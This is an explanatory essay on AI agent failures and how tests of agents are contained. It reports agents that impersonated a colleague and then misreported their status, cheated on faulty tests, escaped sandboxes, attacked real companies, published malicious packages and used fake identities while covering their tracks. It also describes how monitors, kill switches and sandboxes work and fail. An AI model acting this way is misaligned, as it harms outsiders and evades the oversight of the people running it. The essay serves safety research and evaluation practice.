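If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any error ruins the task, its chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to about 90%.

This calculation is too simple because it assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) explains that a small early mistake, such as a wrong ID or a missing filter, can stay in the agent's working material. The agent then treats it as correct in later steps, so the final result may be internally consistent but wrong.

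In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for where the error began in 95 failed runs. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, long before the failure became visible. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model annotated the transcripts, and fewer than half of its annotations were high-confidence.

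In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A supervisor watching for an obvious failure would have seen only an agent waiting, well after it had altered the account.

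Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how damage to a document builds up over repeated edits. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 professional fields and paired each edit with an instruction to reverse it, so a perfect model would end up with the original. The three best models, which were the leading models of spring 2026, preserved 94–97% of the content after two edits but only 72–81% after twenty. The damage grew more slowly than compounding would predict. The best model kept 96.8% after the first pair of edits, which would compound to 72% after ten pairs, but it finished with 81%. Most of the 19 models edited Python code almost without loss.

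*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a way to complete a very long task by dividing it into tiny steps and correcting errors along the way. The method works only if a correct answer to each step is likely and no wrong answer is more likely. Checking each step is much harder when the task involves negotiating with a stranger, and an agent can't take back a sent email.

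### Mistakes about what is real

An agent can also misread its surroundings and act on the mistake. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Flux read its own messages in a shared chat channel and, for about six minutes, mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code in public so that the two could compare.

In another case, a researcher posing as the owner of two agents, Doug and Mira, emailed them to say that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe it, but they checked the story by asking the chat account that the impostor had supposedly stolen. Mira mentioned that this might be a test or a real theft, but didn't work through either possibility. If the theft had been real, both agents would have kept obeying the thief.

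Research tests contain many fictions, such as invented companies, planted secrets and actors playing customers. An agent that mistakes a real computer for part of the test may attack it. An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, which makes the results misleading.

It is hard to keep an agent from recognising a test while also keeping it from mistaking the real internet for one. Researchers can make a sandbox more realistic so that the agent is less likely to recognise the test. But if the sandbox looks exactly like the internet, the agent cannot tell when it has reached the real one. Agents under test did reach the real internet in 2026.

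### People the experimenter never considered

In most studies involving people, the researchers choose the participants. An agent with an email account can choose whom to contact, and it can affect people it never contacts. Ash posted an account of its first week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and named six researchers from the laboratory without asking them. The effects also went beyond the laboratory. Acquaintances told the team that somebody else's agent had put Ash on a public list of "arrests" for stealing the made-up password.

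In a later test, a researcher posed as Ash's owner, told it that someone named "Haman Harasha" was planning violence, and asked it to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed its entire contact list, and within minutes worried recipients were asking the researcher about the message. The message did not defame a real person, because Haman is the villain of the biblical Book of Esther, but nothing in the account suggests that Ash would have stopped if the name had been a real person's.

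Shapira and colleagues think one cause is that agents have no reliable model of whom they serve, who else their actions affect and what they owe each party. The agents in the study tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently or most recently, and a bystander is usually not part of the conversation.

### Agents that influence one another

Several agents working together can behave differently from one agent alone. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking is cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments were preregistered, meaning Vaid fixed the design, analysis and predictions before running them.

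Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The agents had instructions not to bypass the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could honestly submit a correct program that failed the faulty test, or report the problem. Agents that cheated typically wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

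In many of the experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' work. What they saw there made a large difference.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked "accepted" | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
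| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The figures come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. But an accepted cheat had a very large effect, and catching the cheat did not undo that effect. Vaid suggests that other agents treat the "accepted" label as permission and that they learn from the record a method that passes. The second reason would explain why many agents copied even a rejected cheat.

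Agents also cheated without any example. In new teams with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In these networks, where no work carried an "accepted" label, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds when honest agents gave warnings, compared with 30% without warnings.

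It is less clear how long the habit of cheating lasts. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. The difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

These results also depend on the model. About four-fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

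Similar things have happened in less controlled settings. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent in a group working on mathematical proofs found a way to get fraudulent proofs past the grader. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones while looking for good techniques.

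Such cases are harder to interpret than Vaid's experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes this point about a group of OpenAI agents that shared exploits on a message board. Those agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have encouraged them without changing what they did. Vaid chose which agents would see a cheat, which largely rules out that explanation.

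Agents can also pass on caution. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agent Doug warned another agent, Mira, that a researcher was making suspicious requests of them both, and Mira said it would stop complying. The team found no lasting record of this decision in Mira's memory files, so it may have applied only during that conversation.

Testing agents one at a time can miss behaviour that appears only in groups. Group tests are riskier, however, because dozens of agents may copy a bad action before a person notices it.

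### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, want developers to stop at semi-autonomous agents. Their argument has four premises:

1. Autonomy comes in degrees, and each increase hands some control from people to the system. Their scale has five levels. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the highest, the model writes and runs new code.
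2. The risk to people grows with autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues reviewed agent products and earlier research with 14 values in mind. For safety, security and privacy, they concluded that more autonomy means more risk. For others, such as efficiency, it can bring both benefits and risks.
3. The highest level removes an important safeguard. Developers of a less autonomous agent control what code it can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may create security gaps that they did not foresee.
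4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against these harms.

Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm in 1980 as a warning. American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

The failures in *Agents of Chaos* fit the second premise but don't prove it, because Shapira and colleagues did not compare the same agents at different levels of autonomy. Gupta and colleagues did compare similar requests with and without tools, but their simple agents were far from fully autonomous.

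Critics have most to say about the fourth premise. Gabriel and colleagues cite a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI will be worth $2.6–4.4 trillion a year once agents are in wide use, and they expect agents to speed up scientific discovery. These benefits support the case for agents in general, but semi-autonomous ones might provide most of them. To defend full autonomy, critics have to show that human control itself has significant drawbacks. Chan and colleagues supply part of that case by arguing that more agentic systems need less human labour and can find solutions that no person would have specified. For example, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a baffling move. But AlphaGo could search freely because its actions were confined to a board, so its success does not show that an agent needs the same freedom on the internet.

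It is also unclear which agents the argument would forbid. On Mitchell and colleagues' scale, an agent is fully autonomous if it creates and runs new code, which would include ordinary programming assistants. Their narrower definition covers only agents that can do this beyond limits set in advance. Under that definition, an agent that writes code inside a secure sandbox is only semi-autonomous, but it becomes fully autonomous if it finds a way out, so classifying an agent requires knowing how secure its sandbox is. The narrower definition is more sensible, but it turns a ban on a type of software into a requirement to contain it.

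Another objection is that somebody will build these agents anyway, so careful researchers need to understand them first. Chan and colleagues list profit, military competition, scientific prestige and weak regulation as the pressures to build them. They argue that people can campaign against a technology while studying how to reduce its harm. They also acknowledge the danger that preparing for a technology can make it seem inevitable.

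This objection is a strong reason to study agents that already exist but a weaker reason to create more autonomous ones, because researchers can still learn a great deal without them. Vaid used released models, and Shapira and colleagues used software that anyone could download. A laboratory that wants to build a more autonomous agent for research should at least be able to say what it would learn that it could not learn from existing agents.

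## What happened when agents under test reached real systems in 2026?

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each disclosed that agents in their cybersecurity evaluations had acted against real organisations or people. None of these outsiders had agreed to take part.

The tests had much the same purpose, which was to measure how much damage a hacker could do with a model. Developers and governments run such tests by asking the model to break into a simulated network. Many are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to find a piece of secret information (the "flag") on another machine. The testers usually switch off the filters that block hacking, because they would hide what the model can do.

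### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sandbox and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, its latest public model at the time, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can carry out complex cyberattacks in isolation, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026). OpenAI had made both models less likely to refuse to carry out such attacks.

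The models tried to get the answers instead of solving the challenge. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI called them "hyperfocused" on the solution. They used a large amount of computing power and found a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI hosted, which let them reach the internet.

The models affected more outsiders than OpenAI first reported. They had also entered customers' environments at other AI infrastructure services, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). OpenAI added in its technical report that the models had broken into some of its own internal systems.

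### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and found three incidents across six runs. Anthropic published the findings on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises from Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests. A misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic left the machines online, although Anthropic had told the agents that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. Anthropic had also set no limits on where the agents could look for the flag.

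In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs, it ended up attacking the real company. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent spent about 1,800 actions on the fictional target without finding the flag. It then found the real company's web application, downloaded its users' email addresses and deleted a user's account. It stopped when the application no longer responded.

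In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, so that its fictional target would install it. The agent spent most of the run trying to open a PyPI account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Fifteen real systems installed the package before PyPI removed it less than an hour later. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One of these systems leaked its login details, and the agent used them to enter that company's database.

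In the third incident, an internal research model was still working on its target machine when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While searching for it, the model scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into a real company's system. It eventually recognised the company's name and stopped.

Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts, including a January run by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had accidentally made its target unreachable, so it tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into an outside party's machine and read one person's personal information.

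Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other work. Automated checks picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Anthropic has also reported milder cases, which it found when it checked recent internal evaluations of its unreleased models. Some agents had made use of mistakes in how their sandboxes were configured, but none compromised a system outside the sandbox.

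### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In July UK AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, to compare a new simulated network with an older one. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

UK AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they did not have to escape from anything. The access was meant to let them download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. UK AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude wrongly that the challenge could not be solved within the rules.

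In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent real people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code.

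The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in a secure, isolated environment. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being alert. Its general security monitoring revealed the problem by detecting unusual data leaving a test system. UK AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

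### How rare were these failures?

Six bad runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which sounds like a tiny risk. But laboratories repeat these tests thousands of times. If each run fails with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance that all n runs go well is (1 − p)^n. With p = 6/141,006, the chance of at least one failure is about 4% for 1,000 runs and 35% for 10,000. At the UK rate of 10 in 122, it would be 57% for ten runs.

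The runs were not independent, though. Four of Anthropic's six bad runs came from the same exercise and hit the same company, so one coincidence of names led to all four. In the UK test, one bad run made others more likely, because an agent left public messages for other agents working on the challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

Suppose, for example, that one test environment in 100 has an open internet connection by mistake, and one run in ten goes wrong there. The average failure rate is one in 1,000. A laboratory that does 1,000 runs, each in a different environment, has a 63% chance of at least one failure. A laboratory that does all 1,000 runs in one environment has only a 1% chance of any failure, but if that environment has the open connection, about 100 runs will go wrong. When failures cluster like this, the formula overstates the chance of any failure and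 does not show how many may occur together.

Clustering also means that the runs provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs would. If the four runs against the same company count as one event, Anthropic's review found three events, and the estimate for 10,000 runs falls from 35% to 19%. With so few events, the standard 95% confidence interval around that estimate is about 4% to 46%. Even that interval understates the uncertainty, because all three incidents happened in one partner's environments, which were all online by mistake.

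The choice of denominator matters even more. Seven bad runs in 481 million transcripts is a rate about 3,000 times lower than six in 141,006, but the larger search included much work unrelated to hacking. The number of known failures may also be too low. Anthropic's first search missed an incident, and the two affected organisations it had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions.

### How the agents responded to signs that their targets were real

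| Agent | How it interpreted the signs | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but treated it as part of the exercise | Continued until it lost access |
| Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test | Briefly suspected that it was on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation | Continued until its time ran out |
| Internal research model | Tested the internet, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and later recognised a real company | Stopped |
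| Early Opus 4.6 | Nearly always treated outside machines as part of the exercise | Continued until it had used up its computing budget |
| Mythos 5 in the UK test | Called the people it was targeting "personas" | Continued after a public challenge |

In July Anthropic took some comfort that the newest of its three models was the one that stopped, but later experiments made this less reassuring. Anthropic replayed the research model's run from the moment it recognised the company, letting it take up to ten more actions each time, and the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays. It might have stopped after the ten-action limit in others, but its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck.

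Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the agent had clearly said so about 1% of the time.

Anthropic also replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the agent said it was or might be real from about 11% to 88%, but barely changed what the agent did. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet made it drop the original plan every time, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

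By contrast, further evidence that the company was real had no effect on Opus 4.7, which already knew this. But a notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays in which the model touched the system from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining contact was reading. An explicit ban from the operator reduced the share to zero. This agent apparently lacked a clear statement of scope, which Anthropic could have provided in one sentence.

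A one-sentence instruction may not be enough for a long run. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when Anthropic reminded it of its scope immediately before a harmful action, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The original runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction given at the start could have much less effect later.

### Replaying the UK incident

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) describes UK AISI's own replays. In a long task, the software periodically replaces the earlier part of an agent's work with a summary. The team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the agent continue, with simulated responses in place of the real internet, or asked it directly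 about the maintainer and the scope.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the team let it continue, it attacked anyway in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

All the models in this experiment except Opus 5.5, six of the seven, often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would cause real harm. The gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the question, and it was clear in only three models when the team asked just whether the maintainer was real. Still, a researcher who asks an agent whether it understands the rules may learn very little about what it will do.

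Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was engaging in motivated reasoning, favouring conclusions that let it carry on. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. The team listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This evidence comes from what the models wrote about themselves, which nobody can fully verify, but random mistakes would not all support the same conclusion.

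The team then built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether the incident was a one-off. Each had a permitted target, and the team measured how often an agent tried to deliver malicious code to somebody else.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
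| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is the less reassuring of the two. The model mostly held back because it predicted the attack would fail, so a more capable model that decides the same way might go ahead.

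Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suggested far more often that the challenge might be a test of their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or better at noticing when they were being tested.

GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it might be more careful on the real internet. But Mythos 5 made much the same claim in July while it was attacking real people. An agent's belief that nothing is real is therefore a poor reason to ignore what it does.

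Anthropic built a similar simulation and got very different percentages. It recorded severely harmful actions in 82% of runs for Mythos 5, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. It counted more kinds of action, including faking an identity, and its automated tester tried to provoke misbehaviour. Both teams found Mythos 5 the worst, but the gap between their figures for Mythos 5.1 (0.3% and 33%) suggests that neither is much use for predicting what would happen in a real test.

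### Faulty set-up or faulty model?

Anthropic's own account of its incidents changed over the summer. On July 30 it described them as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", a harness being the software that runs an agent through a test. It said Claude had been misinformed and had arguably been reasonable to mistake the real internet for a simulation.

On August 31, Anthropic blamed both its operational security and the models. It named two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. However, it still thought the set-up had contributed.

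In September, Anthropic went further and withdrew its earlier claim about what Claude had believed, because that claim had relied on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic also identified a likely contributor in training. It had prepared exercises that reward a model for giving up when a task is legitimately blocked, but left them out of the final version of Mythos 5 because it doubted their quality and its employees found the version without them more usable. It now thinks leaving them out was a mistake.

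There is a good case for blaming the test set-up. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. Several agents also had tasks that had become impossible, and no way to end them. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working command for ending a broken task without penalty, and the agent used it every time within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 tried to quit without any such encouragement.

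The UK test is the best evidence against the models. Nobody had told those agents that they were offline, and some misbehaved even when they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. Because agents reused one another's accounts, the nine runs are weaker evidence than nine separate failures. Even so, the set-up alone can hardly explain such a large difference between models.

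Unlike Anthropic's agents, OpenAI's models had to break through a barrier. One possible cause of their behaviour is training that accidentally rewards cheating. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 in environments with this flaw and put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. It attacked in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's ordinary models never did. This shows one way such behaviour could arise, but doesn't establish that it arose this way at OpenAI. OpenAI's response includes changes to its infrastructure and training.

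UK AISI also blames both the set-up and the model. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concluded that alignment failures had contributed to the incident, and that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves. This seems right, because every incident needed both a way to reach outsiders and an agent willing to use it. But the set-up explains most of what the early Opus 4.6 did, while the model's own conduct explains much more of the fake identities in the UK test.

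For many researchers, the set-up matters more in practice, regardless of how much each cause contributed. A university team testing another organisation's model usually cannot retrain it, but the team can check that the task is solvable, that the agent can quit and that the network is closed.

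## How should a test be contained, and when may an agent use the live internet?

After the incidents of summer 2026, AI developers and governments began to publish rules for keeping a badly behaved agent away from outsiders. On August 31 Anthropic set out practices for outside organisations that run cybersecurity evaluations on its unreleased models with reduced filters. It singled out these tests because the filters are reduced, because the tests reward an agent for persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and because testers run them many thousands of times.

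### What Anthropic asked of outside testers

By default, the sandbox should have no internet access. An agent usually needs one outside connection, to the developer's servers where its model runs, and testers should allow only that one. They should keep the access keys for it outside the sandbox, where the agent can't find them, and check the whole configuration before every evaluation. Anthropic had relied largely on the configuration to keep agents offline, so a single mistake was enough to let one reach the internet.

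Testers should also attack their own sandbox before using it. They examine its configuration for weaknesses, then tell the model under test to try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. A person supervises closely, the machine stays offline, and ideally all of this happens inside a second sandbox. Checking the network settings would not have prevented the escape at OpenAI, whose models used a flaw that nobody knew about. Anthropic recommends testing at length. If an escape succeeds once in a thousand attempts, ten attempts have only a 1% chance of revealing it.

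The task must be solvable, because an agent that can't complete it as intended often looks for another way, which may take it outside the test's scope. A solvable task makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Every prompt should state the scope, and the UK incident shows why. According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged GPT-5.6 Sol's actions unsanctioned because the task did not require them and they involved real accounts and services outside the simulated network. These criteria are sensible, but UK AISI had not given them to the agent.

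The last practice is live monitoring. An automated monitor with a copy of the scope follows the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the agent leaves the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run. Anthropic had already monitored some high-risk tests live, but it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, and its coverage was weakest for tests run by outsiders.

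Ending a run after a harmful action may be too late. UK AISI contained its incident roughly an hour after detecting it, and Mythos 5's malicious package reached other systems in less time. For its own tests, Anthropic has built a detector that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, which suits such cases much better.

An agent that earns less reward whenever the detector catches it during training could learn to avoid detection. Anthropic says it modified the training version of its detector to avoid encouraging this.

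### Why a boundary should be an instruction

Anthropic tells testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The two sentences have much the same effect while the network is closed. But if the network is open by mistake, the second sentence is false, and an agent that reaches a real website can conclude either that the tester was wrong or that the website is part of the simulation. Concluding that the website is simulated lets the agent carry on with its task, and several agents did so in 2026.

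An instruction not to use the internet applies whether the network is open or closed. If researchers tell an agent only that it has no internet access, the agent breaks no rule by using a connection it finds.

Instructions don't always keep an agent within scope, though. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 often did not follow a reminder of its scope that came a few turns early. The Australian government warns in *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

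Anthropic's false claim was a mistake, but researchers also mislead agents on purpose, with invented companies and planted secrets. Whether this wrongs the agent depends on whether it has interests, which is an open question. The risk to people is a more immediate reason for care. If an agent believes everyone it meets is simulated, it has no reason to stop when a real person objects. Frequent deception might also make models doubt true warnings, although this is a guess.

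Researchers may invent a test's scenario but should never mislead the agent about the test's boundaries. Banning all fictions would rule out most security tests, since few real companies would volunteer as targets. Before telling the agent something, researchers can ask what would happen if it believed the statement and the statement turned out to be false. A made-up company history does little damage, but wrongly telling the agent that nothing it can reach is real could do a great deal.

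Researchers can follow this rule without telling the agent that it is in a test. Human security testers also work under a written scope, so an instruction to leave other systems alone is only weak evidence of a test.

### How OpenAI and UK AISI changed their tests

OpenAI tightened its rules in stages. On August 18, 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold.

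OpenAI also described a new rule for serious alarms. If its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a good rule because the default is to pause when staff are unsure. The monitoring is expensive, adding roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

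The new arrangements failed in part on September 20. An agent working on a training task that involved search found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. The kill switch failure reported in the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* explains part of the delay.

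OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. Its frontier training now runs behind three barriers. A sandbox limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates the work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the live internet.

OpenAI also has its strongest models attack these barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reports that the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between isolated tasks. These results are a reason to keep testing a sandbox after it passes once.

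To stop jobs faster, OpenAI built a central system, which it describes in *Control Room*. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, whether or not the researcher has written a working stop function. If Control Room fails, the output also stops. The 35 seconds do not include the time people need to notice a problem and agree on what to do, but a job now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

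OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) places these measures in a wider three-stage scheme: research, use by staff, and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it enters the next stage. In the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once staff start using a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. The ban on live access therefore covers research but not every use of an unreleased model.

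OpenAI also wants to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is acceptably safe. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI models develop new abilities in ways that are hard to predict.

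In a safety case for an agent experiment, researchers could argue that the agent would not harm outsiders or that it could not, even if it tried. The second claim is usually easier to check, because a team can attack its own sandbox but has no comparable way to establish what an agent will try to do. But a safety case written on September 19 would presumably have included the false claim that OpenAI's training environment was closed. A safety case is only as reliable as the testing behind it, and a company that reviews its own case has an interest in accepting it.

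UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its incident. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (October 1, 2026), it announced it could resume most evaluation activity. It had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency, supported the work. UK AISI described these changes as a first phase.

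On October 12, UK AISI addressed the whole industry in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It warned that AI progress had outpaced several risk management practices and that dangers now emerge during development, before release. It hopes shared best practice will later inform formal standards, but does not want to mandate requirements.

### What a closed test can miss

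Closed tests are safer for outsiders, but they can make an agent look less dangerous than it is. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success sets a lower bound on an agent's abilities, since an agent that breaks into a simulated network has that ability. A failure proves much less, because the agent might have succeeded with a tool it could have quickly downloaded online. This is largely why UK AISI gave its agents internet access.

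The other reason is that models may act differently in test environments than in use, as RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* cautions. It is also hard to keep an agent from recognising a test. In April 2026 UK AISI ran an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was. The agent still worked out the organisation's name, reconstructed a timeline of some of its research and inferred who one of its human operators was.

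Good behaviour in a closed test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Bad behaviour is more informative, although an agent that recognises that it is in a simulation may do things there that it would not do to a real person.

Live access doesn't remove this uncertainty. Mythos 5 was on the real internet in July and still treated the people it was attacking as fictional. UK AISI also acknowledged that its combination of open internet access and disabled filters did not reflect how the public uses these models. Such a test is realistic for an attacker who has removed the filters but much less so for an ordinary customer.

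Closed tests can also be informative about behaviour. Much of the best evidence on why Mythos 5 attacked outsiders comes from replays with a simulated internet, which researchers could not responsibly have run with real people as targets.

### The case for limited live access

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular, which built the exercises in Anthropic's July incidents, defends live internet access for some tests. It argues that real attackers rely on the internet, so a test without it is less realistic. If a test is meant to show how dangerous a model would be in an attacker's hands, an unrealistic one might lead a developer to release a model that it should have held back. That release could harm far more people than a careful experiment would put at risk.

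The industry has debated this argument in public. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) notes that online testing would be a major shift, because technology firms have isolated their sandboxes for a generation to avoid collateral damage. Firms developed this practice for malware and mobile apps, and an agent that can look for new ways out of a sandbox seems to need isolation more than those programs did.

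Live testing also puts the risk on strangers while the laboratory gets the results. A team often doesn't need the whole internet. If an agent needs standard software tools, for example, the team can copy them into the sandbox beforehand.

Giving an agent a limited internet connection is less safe than giving it an offline copy of what it needs, because the agent may be able to use one approved outside service to reach others. In July, OpenAI's models reached the internet through an internal service for fetching software packages, the sort of service a team might leave open for convenience.

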